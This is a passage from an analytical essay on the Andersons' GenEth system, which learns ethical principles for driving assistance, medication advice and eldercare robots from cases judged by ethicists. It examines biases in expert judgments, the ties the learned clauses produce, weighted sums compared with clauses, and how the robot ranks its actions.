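*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) gives more direct evidence about experts. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone drops a person into its path by pulling a lever. Participants saw the two scenarios in random order and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

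Switch got an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Push moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated the two the same, and when Push came first, 45% did. The philosophers showed about the same order effects as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two scenarios the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

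Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects, and neither did being familiar with the problems or already having a stable opinion on them.

The same people also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Half of the descriptions gave the number who would be saved and half gave the number who would die, though the outcomes were the same. In the first such scenario they saw, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32% did when it was about people saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

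The choices would be rational if readers took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that they did, because the wording affected choices less in the second scenario than in the first, and because experts should have known that the numbers were exact.

The order effects are only a limited problem for the Andersons' method, because philosophers disagree about trolley problems and the Andersons want cases on which ethicists agree. Judgements of Switch, the less clear-cut action, also shifted the most. The wording effect is more worrying. With one wording, 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble, and with the other, 68% preferred the certain option. Someone who collected verdicts with a single wording would have found a large majority and no sign of a problem. If somebody entered both wordings, GenEth would detect a contradiction, and since no feature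 separates the two cases, the ethicists would have to withdraw a verdict.

It is less clear whether such effects carry over to general principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order of the scenarios also changed which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means to save others as worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 paper, 62% endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect didn't replicate. But further studies have confirmed the effects on particular cases, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. This is awkward for a method that learns from particular cases on the assumption that they are easier to judge.

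The Andersons could reduce the problem with fairly little effort. Several ethicists could judge the cases separately, in different orders and with different wordings, and GenEth could receive only the verdicts that stayed the same. The GenEth paper describes no such procedure. The Andersons did give the driving cases to five ethicists, including the project's own, but only to test the finished principle.

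### When the ethicists disagree

Hooker and Kim's other objection is that a machine can't always stay out of a dispute, since not choosing is itself a choice. The driving cases support this objection, because "do not take control" is one of the two actions, and in case 6 a car that leaves the decision to others runs over the pedestrian. The Andersons can keep a machine out of a whole domain, but once it is on the road, it needs an action to take when a disputed case comes up.

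In the 2021 discussion, Michael Anderson proposes choosing either action when duties are closely matched and time runs out. This seems sensible for a near tie. But ethicists who disagree rarely think the question is a tie, and each may think the other's choice is seriously wrong.

A machine could also set out the conflict and leave the decision to its user, as does the program described in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a patient refuses medication. The risk to her health has a weight of 7 and her refusal a weight of 9, so the program slightly recommends not giving it, but a human operator can overrule it. Because the operator needs time to decide, this approach suits a hospital ward better than a car that must brake within a second.

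In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (2020), Awad, Anderson and colleagues suggest that policy experts who can't reach a consensus may use citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker. This relaxes the Andersons' earlier position by letting a machine act on a question that experts haven't settled. Awad and colleagues argue that a public vote produces a definite answer, is democratic, and makes people more willing to accept the technology. They still want experts to oversee the process, because the public can be biased or badly informed and a majority can mistreat a minority.

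In their procedure, experts first choose the features that may conflict, and researchers write dilemmas that combine them systematically. Members of the public then say what the machine should do in each dilemma. The majority's choice becomes the verdict, and inductive logic programming turns the verdicts into a rule for the machine and a policy that people can read.

Awad and colleagues tried this on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare. The dilemmas varied the number of people on each side, their gender, and whether they were crossing legally. Half involved only adults and half only children. In one dilemma, the car can continue and kill two men who are crossing legally, or swerve and kill a woman who is crossing illegally. The six duties were to maximise the number of persons, females, adults, law-abiding people, males and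 young people spared. In that order, swerving had the values (2, −1, 2, 2, 2, 0) and continuing had (1, 1, 1, −1, −2, 0). The majority preferred to swerve, so the case was the values for swerving minus those for continuing, (1, −2, 1, 3, 4, 0).

The verdicts came from about 15,500 responses by about 1,200 people, with 400 to 1,800 responses per dilemma. Most users of the site are college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and Awad and colleagues say a nationally representative sample would be better. A case doesn't record the size of the majority, so a vote of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

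In all 16 dilemmas, the majority spared the people who were crossing legally. The differential for lawfulness is always 3, so a rule that only required the action to do better on lawfulness would reproduce every verdict. Awad and colleagues report a more complicated rule, which also sets minimums for females, males and young people. Suppose a car must kill either one adult who is crossing legally or two children who are crossing illegally. The simpler rule would spare the adult. The reported rule returns true for neither action, because sparing the adult falls short of the minimum for young people and sparing the children falls short of the minimum for lawfulness. Respondents never chose between adults and children in these dilemmas, so this result comes from the learning program and not from public opinion.

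The readable policy has a worse problem. Awad and colleagues derive it with a simpler procedure, which takes the lowest differential on each duty across all the cases. However, the manuscript's worked table still has the earlier, invented verdicts for the four dilemmas on which the public disagreed with them. The resulting minimum for lawfulness is −3, which both actions meet in every dilemma, and the policy even accepts the negative of the case about the two men and the woman. With the public's actual verdicts, the minimum for lawfulness is 3, and an action may save one person fewer. That is a clear policy of sparing people who cross legally even if one more person dies, and it doesn't mention gender.

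The experts' choice of features matters as much as the vote. Awad and colleagues cite a German ethics commission whose guidelines for automated vehicles prohibit any distinction by age or gender, a rule they find hard to argue against. Experts who followed that rule would have removed four of the six duties before anyone voted. Awad and colleagues say they don't defend these features as a guide to policy, and concede that experts' choice of features is often biased. They suggest that citizens could help choose the features, with experts screening the result, but leave the design of that stage to future work.

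## Learning a principle from judged cases

Once its cases no longer contradict one another, GenEth looks for a principle that reproduces every verdict and also covers pairs of actions that nobody has judged. Anderson and Anderson write a principle as a test, p(a1, a2), which returns true if action a1 is ethically preferable to action a2. The test consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for every duty differential:

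p(a1, a2) is true if (Δd1 ≥ v1 and Δd2 ≥ v2 and … and Δdn ≥ vn), or if the differentials meet another such list of minimums.

Here Δd1 is the differential on the first duty, and v1 is the clause's minimum for it. If a minimum is the lowest possible differential, that duty doesn't affect whether the clause is satisfied.

A principle is complete if it returns true for every positive case and consistent if it returns false for every negative case. Inductive logic programming is machine learning that finds logical rules with both properties. Anderson and colleagues chose it because they didn't know how the duties would be related, for example whether the relationships would be transitive, and they wanted a format that required few assumptions. Inductive logic programming can learn rules about relations among several objects, such as who is whose grandparent, but GenEth's clauses only compare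 numbers with minimums. By 2014 the Andersons thought ethical principles didn't seem to need anything richer.

### Raising the minimums

Anderson and Anderson explain the procedure with a single duty whose values run from −1 to 1, so the differential between two actions runs from −2 to 2. In their only case, the preferable action satisfies the duty and the other violates it, which gives a differential of 2. Reversing the pair gives a negative case with a differential of −2. A principle that required exactly 2 would fit this case but would not cover pairs with any other differential. GenEth starts with a minimum of −2, which every pair meets, and raises it to −1, which excludes the negative case. The resulting principle also gives the right answer for a differential of 1.

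The principle also returns true for a differential of 0, although neither action is then better. Counting such pairs as negative would raise the minimum to 1. The Andersons use this example to show why a principle's outputs for unjudged pairs are provisional.

When there are several duties, GenEth raises the minimums of its first clause until the clause covers no negative cases. If this also excludes some positive cases, GenEth adds another clause with all its minimums at their lowest, and raises these until the clause covers no negative cases but still covers at least one positive case that the earlier clauses exclude. It keeps adding clauses until together they cover every positive case.

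In the six driving cases, GenEth starts with only three duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In Case 1, the driver is already steering around an object. The differentials for the three duties, in that order, are (0, 0, 2), and the negative of the case is (0, 0, −2). GenEth first sets the minimums to (−2, −2, −2), then raises the last one to −1, which excludes the negative and still admits Case 1.

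Case 2, the driver who weaves in and out of the lane, is (0, 2, −2), and its negative is (0, −2, 2). GenEth goes back to (−2, −2, −2) and now has two negative cases to exclude. Raising the minimum for lane to −1 excludes the negative of case 2, and raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 excludes the negative of case 1. But the second change also excludes case 2, which has −2 on autonomy, so case 2 needs its own clause. Case 2 differs from the negative of case 1 only on lane, where it has 2 and the negative has 0, so the new clause must require at least 1 there. The resulting principle is ((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)). Under it, one action is preferable to another if it is better for staying in lane, or if it is at most 1 worse on both lane and autonomy.

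Case 3, the drive to the hospital, introduces the duties about speed and harm but leaves the clauses alone, because they already give the right verdict. Case 4, with the hay bale and the vehicle close behind, requires a third clause. After four cases, the principle returns true if

- the differential for lane is at least 1, or
- the differential for collisions is at least 1, or
- the differentials for lane and autonomy are at least −1 and the one for harm is at least −3.

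The principle learned from four cases would let the car hit a pedestrian in case 6. Taking control has the differentials (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), which meet none of the principle's three clauses, while leaving the driver alone has (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), which meet the last clause. The principle would also let the driver in case 5 keep driving far above the speed limit. GenEth corrected both mistakes when the ethicist entered those cases.

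### The driving principle and its ties

From all six cases, GenEth learned five clauses. Duties without a minimum in the table have no effect on the clause.

| Clause | Minimum differentials | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staying in lane 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Preventing collisions 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Preventing harm 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | Keeping to the speed limit 1, preventing harm −1 | 5 |
| 5 | Lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm −1 each | 1 |

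(The text of the GenEth paper swaps clauses 4 and 5 when it matches them to cases.) The principle is complete and consistent, and Anderson and Anderson summarize it sensibly: staying in lane matters, and cars should avoid collisions and harm to people and should prevent speeding unless it may be an attempt to save a life.

Suppose the car is driving itself and a person steps into its lane. It can stay in the lane and hit the person, or swerve out of the lane and spare them. Swerving is 2 better on harm and 2 worse on lane, so it meets clause 3 and is preferable to staying. But staying is 2 better on lane, so it meets clause 1 and is preferable to swerving. The Andersons treat two actions as equally good when each is preferable to the other under the test, so a car that followed this principle could do either.

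The same thing happens whenever two of the first three clauses favour different actions, as when a car must leave its lane to avoid an object, or hit a wall to avoid a person. The principle returns true in both directions for 12,995 of the 18,225 possible lists of differentials, or 71%. Many of these lists would never occur on a road, but the case of the pedestrian in the lane is realistic.

The ties come from the choice of cases. All six concern whether to take control from the driver, and none involves a conflict among staying in lane, avoiding collisions and preventing harm, so GenEth did not have to give any of these clauses priority over another.

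The clauses can also apply too broadly when there is no tie. The driver in case 5 was *greatly* above the speed limit, with a differential of 4. GenEth set the minimum at 1, the lowest number that excluded the negative cases, so the car would also take control from a driver slightly above the limit.

Anderson and Anderson published the same principle again in 2015. Both times they said that it came from relatively few cases, that it didn't cover everything one might expect of an assisted driving system, and that more cases would probably refine it. The pedestrian case would do so if an ethicist entered it and preferred swerving, since clause 1 could then be changed to require both at least 1 on lane and at least −1 on harm. Staying in lane would then fail the clause, and case 2 would still pass. GenEth also helps users find such cases by prompting them for combinations of duties that the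 principle doesn't yet represent.

However, adding one case resolves only one conflict. The choice between a wall and a person would still be a tie until somebody entered a case for it too. GenEth automatically detects contradictions between verdicts, but this check would miss the tie because nobody has judged that pair.

In the Andersons' work on medication reminders, a new case led to a successful refinement of the principle. The original principle made it preferable not to notify the overseer when a patient refused a drug that would benefit him only slightly. Anderson and Anderson then entered a case in which the patient didn't respond. The duty values were the same, but the ethicist now preferred notifying, so GenEth reported a contradiction. The contradiction came to light because someone had thought to include an unresponsive patient, and the user resolved it by adding interaction as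 a feature. GenEth then learned a new clause that makes notifying preferable when it scores at least 1 higher on interaction than not notifying.

### MedEthEx and the argument against weighted sums

A simpler principle would give each duty a fixed weight, multiply each differential by its weight, and prefer the first action if the total is positive. Anderson and colleagues rejected this approach because of MedEthEx, their program for advising on patients who refuse treatment.

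MedEthEx uses three duties, which concern harm, benefit and autonomy. A patient's refusal can lead to no harm, some harm or severe harm. The patient can lose no benefit, some or a great deal, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases, and the program learned from four of them.

| Case | Patient's refusal | Preferable | Differentials (harm, benefit, autonomy) |
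|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| 2 | Refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, after hearing false rumours about its safety | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3 | Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
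| 4 | Refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, apparently because he is depressed | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The program learned one clause from each case. The first requires only a differential of at least 3 on autonomy, so the worker accepts any fully autonomous refusal. The second requires at least −1 on harm, −3 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, so the worker can accept a less autonomous refusal when little is at stake. The worker tries again under the third and fourth clauses if doing so is at least 1 better on harm or at least 3 better on benefit, and at most 2 worse on autonomy. The first three clauses cover eight, one and five cases respectively beyond those they were learned from, so the four clauses together cover all 18.

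No weights h, b and a for harm, benefit and autonomy fit even the four training cases. In case 3, 2 points of harm and 2 of benefit outweigh 2 points of autonomy, so h + b > a. In case 1, 3 points of autonomy outweigh 4 of harm and 4 of benefit, so 3a > 4(h + b). Together these give 3a > 4a, which is possible only if a is negative. A negative a would count respect for autonomy against an action, and it doesn't fit the other two cases. Case 2 requires a > b, so b would also be negative and 2b would be less than a, but case 4 requires 2b > a.

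This proof is correct, but it depends on the numbers the Andersons gave to autonomy. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 2, and accepting a less autonomous one 1. If the first score were 6, the differential in case 1 would be 7 instead of 3, and weights of 11 for harm, 6 for benefit and 10 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts. The margin in case 1 would be small but positive (70 − 44 − 24 = 2). GenEth also widens ranges, so changing the 2 to a 6 would not depart far from the method.

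The clauses still have an advantage. The 6 works only because severe harm scores no more than 2. If somebody later added a worse degree of harm, a weighted sum might let it override a fully autonomous refusal, and the designer would have to raise the 6 again. If ethicists think a competent patient's considered refusal is final, the clause for autonomy expresses that directly, because it protects the refusal however bad the harm is.

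MedEthEx's argument also doesn't hold for driving. With weights of 1 for collisions, 2 for lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for speed and 2 for harm, the six driving cases have totals of 2, 2, 4, 7, 2 and 2. All are positive, so the weighted sum gives the correct verdict in each case. These weights produce a tie when a pedestrian is in the lane, because 2 points of lane and 2 points of harm each contribute 4. If the weight for harm is 3, the sum still fits all six cases and favours sparing the pedestrian.

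A weighted sum almost always gives a definite answer, but here the answer depends on weights that the ethicist's verdicts do not determine. If the weight for harm goes back to 2 and the weight for lane rises to 4, the sum also fits all six cases, but the car now stays in its lane and hits the person. The example therefore does not show that weighted sums are better for driving.

### Different principles from the same cases

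Clauses leave just as much open. The most cautious principle for the driving cases has six clauses, each of which copies the differentials of one case as its minimums. It returns true only when an action does at least as well, duty by duty, as the preferable action did in a judged case. Anderson and colleagues call this step common sense. GenEth is at the other extreme and keeps its minimums as low as the negative cases allow. Here is what happens to the pedestrian under five principles that all fit the six cases:

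| Principle | Stay in lane and hit the person, or swerve? |
|---|---|
| GenEth's five clauses | Each is preferable to the other |
| Six clauses copied from the cases | Neither is preferable |
| Weights of 1, 2, 1, 1, 3 | Swerve |
| Weights of 1, 4, 1, 1, 2 | Stay in lane |
| Fixed order: harm first, then lane, speed, autonomy | Swerve |

The last principle prefers whichever action is better on harm. If the actions are equal on harm, it compares them on lane, then speed, then autonomy.

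Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of clauses would cover MedEthEx's cases. They say that their program is biased towards constraining as few duties as possible, and that it treats a region without negative cases as positive until there is evidence to the contrary. This bias partly determined their result. In training case 3, trying again is better for the patient on both harm and benefit. The program required an improvement only on harm, but it could also have required one on benefit and still covered every training case. The stricter clause would have failed when a refusal led to some harm but no other loss of benefit to the patient. The bias produced the right answer there, and one could defend it on moral grounds, since Ross thought the duty not to harm more stringent than the duty to help, but the program had no information about Ross's view.

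The assumption that unjudged pairs are positive until shown otherwise was safe in MedEthEx because harm and benefit never favour different actions in its 18 cases. Only autonomy conflicts with them, so the program had one conflict to settle. In driving, each of five duties can conflict with any other, and the same assumption produces the ties.

GenEth's clause for collisions is also unnecessary to fit the six driving cases, because Case 4 meets the clause for harm as well. If the driver is about to hit a bollard and nobody is at risk, taking control and leaving the driver alone are tied with the collision clause, but leaving the driver alone is preferable without it. The cases don't settle whether preventing minor damage to the car justifies overriding the driver.

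Designers could keep the most cautious principle alongside GenEth's and send an ethicist the pairs on which the two differ, starting with those most likely to occur. The ethicist could then judge GenEth's ties before the car had to act on them.

### Decision trees and support vector machines

Anderson and Anderson compared inductive logic programming with two better-known machine learning methods. One of these, the decision tree, sorts examples by a series of questions, each depending on the previous answer. They report that a tree learned from the driving cases covers fewer unjudged examples than GenEth's principle and is harder to understand, whatever method one uses to choose the questions.

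Whether the second complaint holds depends on the tree. The fixed order above is itself a decision tree, and it seems easier to grasp than five clauses. It has other faults, since it ignores collisions and lets the slightest difference in harm override everything else, which Ross would have disliked.

More coverage is better only up to a point, contrary to the first complaint. If one action is preferable to another, the reverse should be false, so a principle without ties can return true for at most half of the possible lists of differentials. The fixed order returns true for 9,108 of the 18,225 lists, almost exactly half, while GenEth's principle returns true for 15,610. The extra coverage consists of ties, including the verdict that hitting the pedestrian is preferable to swerving.

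A support vector machine learns a boundary, possibly curved, between positive and negative examples, so it could handle cases that no weighted sum fits. The Andersons object that it gives almost no explanation of its answers. One can extract readable rules from it afterwards, but they note that these rules may overlap or leave gaps, or that extracting them may use up some of the training cases. They also consider inductive logic programming better suited to a field where few cases have agreed answers.

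Their strongest point is about explanation. The machine uses GenEth's clauses to compare actions, so a clause that returned true is really part of the reason for the choice. The explanation can still be misleading. GenEth's display links case 4 to the clause for collisions, so the stated reason for taking control is a less serious crash (a differential of 1), although preventing harm to people has a differential of 4.

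Rules extracted from another system are at best a good approximation of it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces readable rules about agents that learned by trial and error, in tasks that include an intersection and a robotic warehouse. The rules describe what an agent does, not what it ought to do. Unlike GenEth, the method therefore needs a measure of how well the rules match the agent's behaviour, which Veronese and colleagues call the activation rate.

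However, GenEth must reproduce every verdict exactly, so if an ethicist misjudges a case, the program will change its clauses or add a new one to match the mistake. Statistical methods can usually leave a few examples misclassified. With six cases it would be hard to tell a mistake from an important exception, but people who train scoring models on thousands of comparisons can accept some errors.

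### Later systems

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi apply inductive logic programming to customer service in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019). A trainer gives their system examples of ethical and unethical conduct towards customers, and the system learns rules for identifying unethical conduct. These rules can depend on whether a claim lacks supporting evidence, spreads a false belief (for example, that only one product can save the customer), or exploits emotions like fear or rage.

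When GenEth receives a new case, it resets its minimums to their lowest values and learns again from all its cases. Dyoub and colleagues instead use ILED, an incremental learner, which forms a rule from the first case and revises it when it fails to cover a new one. Incremental learning suits a system that receives cases one by one over a long time. Their experiment was preliminary and used a small set of examples.

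Their rules also label one act at a time, so a chatbot can use them to reject a reply that plays on a customer's fear, but not to choose the least bad of several unethical replies. Each condition is either present or absent, so a slight exaggeration counts as much as a dangerous lie.

Other researchers have gone back to weights. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes an adviser for medical ethics, the field MedEthEx was built for. The adviser is a network of connected nodes. For example, a node for autonomy may pass its value to a node for following the patient's treatment preference. The values circulate for several steps until they settle, and an output node gives the recommendation. The designers set the weights of the connections with a genetic algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm starts with random guesses, picks those that give the best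 results on example cases, and refines them over many generations.

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, start from a philosophical account close to Ross's, in which an act is required, forbidden or permissible depending on how reasons of different weights interact. They too learn the weights from data. They combine the weights using argumentation theory, a branch of logic that studies how arguments defeat one another, rather than the simple sum that MedEthEx's cases rule out.

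## From principle to action in an eldercare robot

The value driven agent that Anderson, Anderson and Berenz built for eldercare chooses among six actions. It can charge its battery, remind a patient to take a medication and bring it to him, engage a patient who hasn't moved for a while, warn a patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a position where it waits for a task ("seek task"). The learned principle can compare any two of these actions given their duty values, which a second piece of learned software supplies.

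Liao and colleagues describe the whole cycle. The robot reduces its sensor readings and the overseer's instructions to ten yes-or-no perceptions. Two record whether the battery is low and whether it is full. Three record whether a dose of medication is due, whether the robot has reminded the patient, and whether he has refused. Three more record whether he has kept still too long, whether the robot has tried to engage him, and whether he fails to interact. The last two record whether the robot has warned him and whether he ignored the warning.

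A decision tree uses these ten answers to give each action a value for each of seven duties. An ordinary sorting routine then ranks the actions, using the principle to compare two at a time. The robot performs the top-ranked action.

The tree must produce 42 numbers for each situation, or 43,008 for the 1,024 situations that the perceptions can distinguish. The project ethicist gives complete tables of values for only some situations, and a learning program builds the tree from them. The ethicist therefore influences the robot in two ways, by judging the cases behind the principle and by filling in these tables. Mistakes in the tables are probably harder to notice than mistakes in the judgments, because GenEth checks for verdicts that contradict each other and the tables contain no verdicts.

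### A patient refuses his medication

In the example that Liao and colleagues work through, it is time for a patient's medication, the robot has reminded him, and he has refused. The battery is fully charged, and the other six perceptions are false. The tree gives these values:

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
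| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Maximise good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only warning and notifying address the harm from the missed dose, and notifying goes further against the patient's wishes than warning does. Seeking a task is the only action that satisfies the duty to maximise good, presumably because the robot may find somebody to help.

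The principle's ten clauses set these minimum differentials, where −4 places no restriction on a duty:

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
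| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

Clause 7 matters most here. It makes an action preferable if it is at least 1 better at minimising harm, no more than 1 worse on commitments, no more than 2 worse on good, and no worse at preventing immobility. Subtracting each rival's values from those of "warn" gives these results:

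| Warn compared with | Differentials | Clauses met |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 3, 5 |
| Seek task | (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −1, 0) | 7 |
| Charge | (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) | 7, 10 |
| Engage | (0, 1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) | 7, 10 |
| Remind | (1, 1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) | 7, 8, 10 |

Subtracting warn's scores from those of any of the other five actions satisfies no clause, so "warn" comes first. The full order is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind. Notifying beats seeking a task by clause 7, seeking a task beats charging by clause 4, charging beats engaging by clause 5, and engaging beats reminding by clauses 5 and 8. Liao and colleagues also list clause 8 for charging over engaging, but that clause requires a gain of 1 on commitments, and both actions score 0.

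The result depends heavily on the harm values. Suppose the tree failed to detect the danger and gave every action a 0 for harm. Compared with warning, seeking a task would then be 2 better on good, 1 better on autonomy and 1 worse on readiness, which meets clauses 3 and 4. It would also beat the other four actions, so the robot, applying the principle as intended, would leave a patient who needs his heart drug and look for another task.

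None of the robot's ten perceptions concerns how badly the patient needs the medication. If the refused pill were a vitamin, a 0 for harm would be correct and leaving the patient alone would be reasonable. But unless the overseer's instructions change one of the perceptions, the robot gives the same warning about a vitamin as about a heart drug. The handwritten rule "report every refusal" has the same weakness. A better principle wouldn't remove it here, because the description of the situation leaves out the patient's need for the medication.

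Under clause 7, a gain of 1 on harm is also enough to outweigh the largest possible loss of autonomy, whereas MedEthEx treated a fully autonomous refusal as final. A robot with this principle could therefore warn, and later report, a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The difference is defensible, since a message to a doctor doesn't force the patient to take the antibiotic and the doctor can still accept the refusal. But this defense depends on someone who handles the report giving the refusal the weight that MedEthEx gave it.

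"Warn" also can't keep ranking first. The robot is supposed to notify the overseer if a warning gets no positive response, but with the values above it would warn again, because warning violates autonomy less than notifying does. The principle doesn't change after the warning, so the tree has to make notifying rank first by giving different values once "warned" or "ignored warning" becomes true. The robot's behavior of warning first and notifying later therefore depends largely on the tree.

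### Values that change with time

The slides by Anderson and colleagues contain a table for another situation, in which reminding ranks first. Reminding scores 1 on commitments and the five other actions score −1, while all the harm values are 0. The difference of 2 on commitments means that reminding meets clause 8 against each of the other actions. In the refusal example, reminding's value on commitments falls to −1 and the harm values are no longer all 0, so the robot moves from reminding to warning.

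In this design, duty values change abruptly when a perception changes, whereas the Andersons' earlier robot, the Nao of 2010, changed them gradually. Anderson and Anderson explain that the overseer entered when a medication was due, the most harm that missing it could do (for example none, some or considerable), and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The overseer also entered the most good to expect from the medication and how many hours it would take to lose that benefit. The robot used this information to calculate how fast the duty values should change, and adjusted them as time passed.

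Suppose missing a dose would do considerable harm, recorded as 2, after four hours. If the harm grows steadily, it reaches 1 after two hours, and the duty to prevent harm can then begin to count against accepting another delay. If missing the drug does no harm, that duty never counts against a delay, though the robot may still act if the patient is about to lose a large benefit. The 2010 robot had fewer actions than its successor, but its inputs distinguished a vitamin from a heart drug.

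Liao and colleagues consider the same refusal with a faulty battery, which the robot perceives as both low and fully charged. The original robot can't deal with this contradiction, so they add a perception that the battery is abnormal and two rules: a low battery isn't fully charged, and a fully charged battery isn't low if it is normal. Because the battery is abnormal, the second rule doesn't apply, and the robot concludes that the battery is low.

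Charging now scores 2 on readiness, but "warn" still comes first, because clause 7 has no minimum for readiness either. This fits Michael Anderson's view in the 2021 discussion that the robot's duty to maintain itself should sometimes give way, for example when great harm might befall its user. He adds that the duty exists so that the robot can keep fulfilling its other duties, and doesn't give the robot moral status. But a robot whose battery dies on the way to the nurse prevents no harm. Clause 7 can't account for this, so the tree would have to lower the harm value of notifying when the battery is nearly empty.

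### Ties

The low battery also produces a tie that Liao and colleagues overlook. Charging is now 3 better than seeking a task on readiness and 2 worse on good, which exactly meets clause 9. Seeking a task is 3 worse on readiness and 2 better on good, which meets clause 4, so each action is preferable to the other under the principle. Liao and colleagues report that the comparisons are the same as with a full battery, when seeking a task beat charging. The tie doesn't affect the robot's choice, since warning beats both.

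When actions tie for best, Anderson and Anderson let the robot choose any of them. Liao and colleagues say there is no ethical justification for choosing one over another. An arbitrary choice seems fine between charging and seeking a task, but it is much less acceptable in the driving example, where swerving tied with hitting a pedestrian because nobody had entered a case about them. The robot can't distinguish a real moral tie from a gap in its cases, so it chooses arbitrarily in both.

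Choosing at random each time it sorts its actions could also make a robot set off for its charger, turn round, and set off again. Continuing with the current action unless another is strictly preferable would prevent this.

### What ran on the robots

According to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010), the Nao robot then had only three duties to balance: letting the patient benefit from the medication, preventing harm to him, and respecting his autonomy. Michael Anderson told UConn Today that people would trust robots more and let them do more if they had built-in ethics.

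The later robot had to make the six-way choice while also walking, listening and keeping its balance. In slides by Anderson and colleagues, a decision module passes the preferred action to Playful, software that coordinates the robot's behaviour. Playful works through NAOqi, the Nao's own control software. With an earlier version of the coordinating software, the robot could make the decision about ten times a second, fast enough to drop one task soon after something more pressing came up. Anderson and colleagues used the method in both a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

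The principle controls only the high-level choice. Anderson and Anderson explain that the robot carries out its chosen goal through a series of smaller actions that they don't consider ethically significant in themselves. Yet in the 2021 discussion, Susan Leigh Anderson says that all of a machine's actions, however trivial, should fall under the principle. The two statements are hard to reconcile. A robot that has correctly decided to warn a patient can still do it loudly in front of his visitors, or block somebody's walking frame on the way, and neither problem is reflected in the duty values.

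These demonstrations showed that a machine could run the whole cycle, from perceptions to a physical act. They are much weaker evidence of how well it would treat patients over months. In an evaluation published in 2015, Anderson and Anderson asked ethicists multiple-choice questions about dilemmas, which tested the principles but not the robots. That evaluation wouldn't reveal whether a tree assigned the wrong values or a microphone error turned "not yet" into a refusal.

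### Explaining a choice by clause and case

Anderson and Anderson would justify a choice by the clauses that make it preferable to the alternatives, and then by analogy with the cases those clauses were learned from. For the refusal, the explanation of why the robot didn't look for other tasks would begin with clause 7, the only clause satisfied when "warn" is compared with "seek task". It would then present a case in which ethicists preferred the action that prevented more harm.

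When several clauses hold, the explanation depends on which one the software cites. Liao and colleagues cite clause 5 to explain why warning is preferred to notifying. Clause 5 only requires the action to be no worse on six duties and at most 1 worse on readiness, so citing it gives the patient little information. Clause 3 also holds, and it requires a gain of at least 1 on autonomy. The two actions differ only on autonomy, so clause 3 gives the better explanation, though both are accurate. The two clauses would also be traced to different cases.

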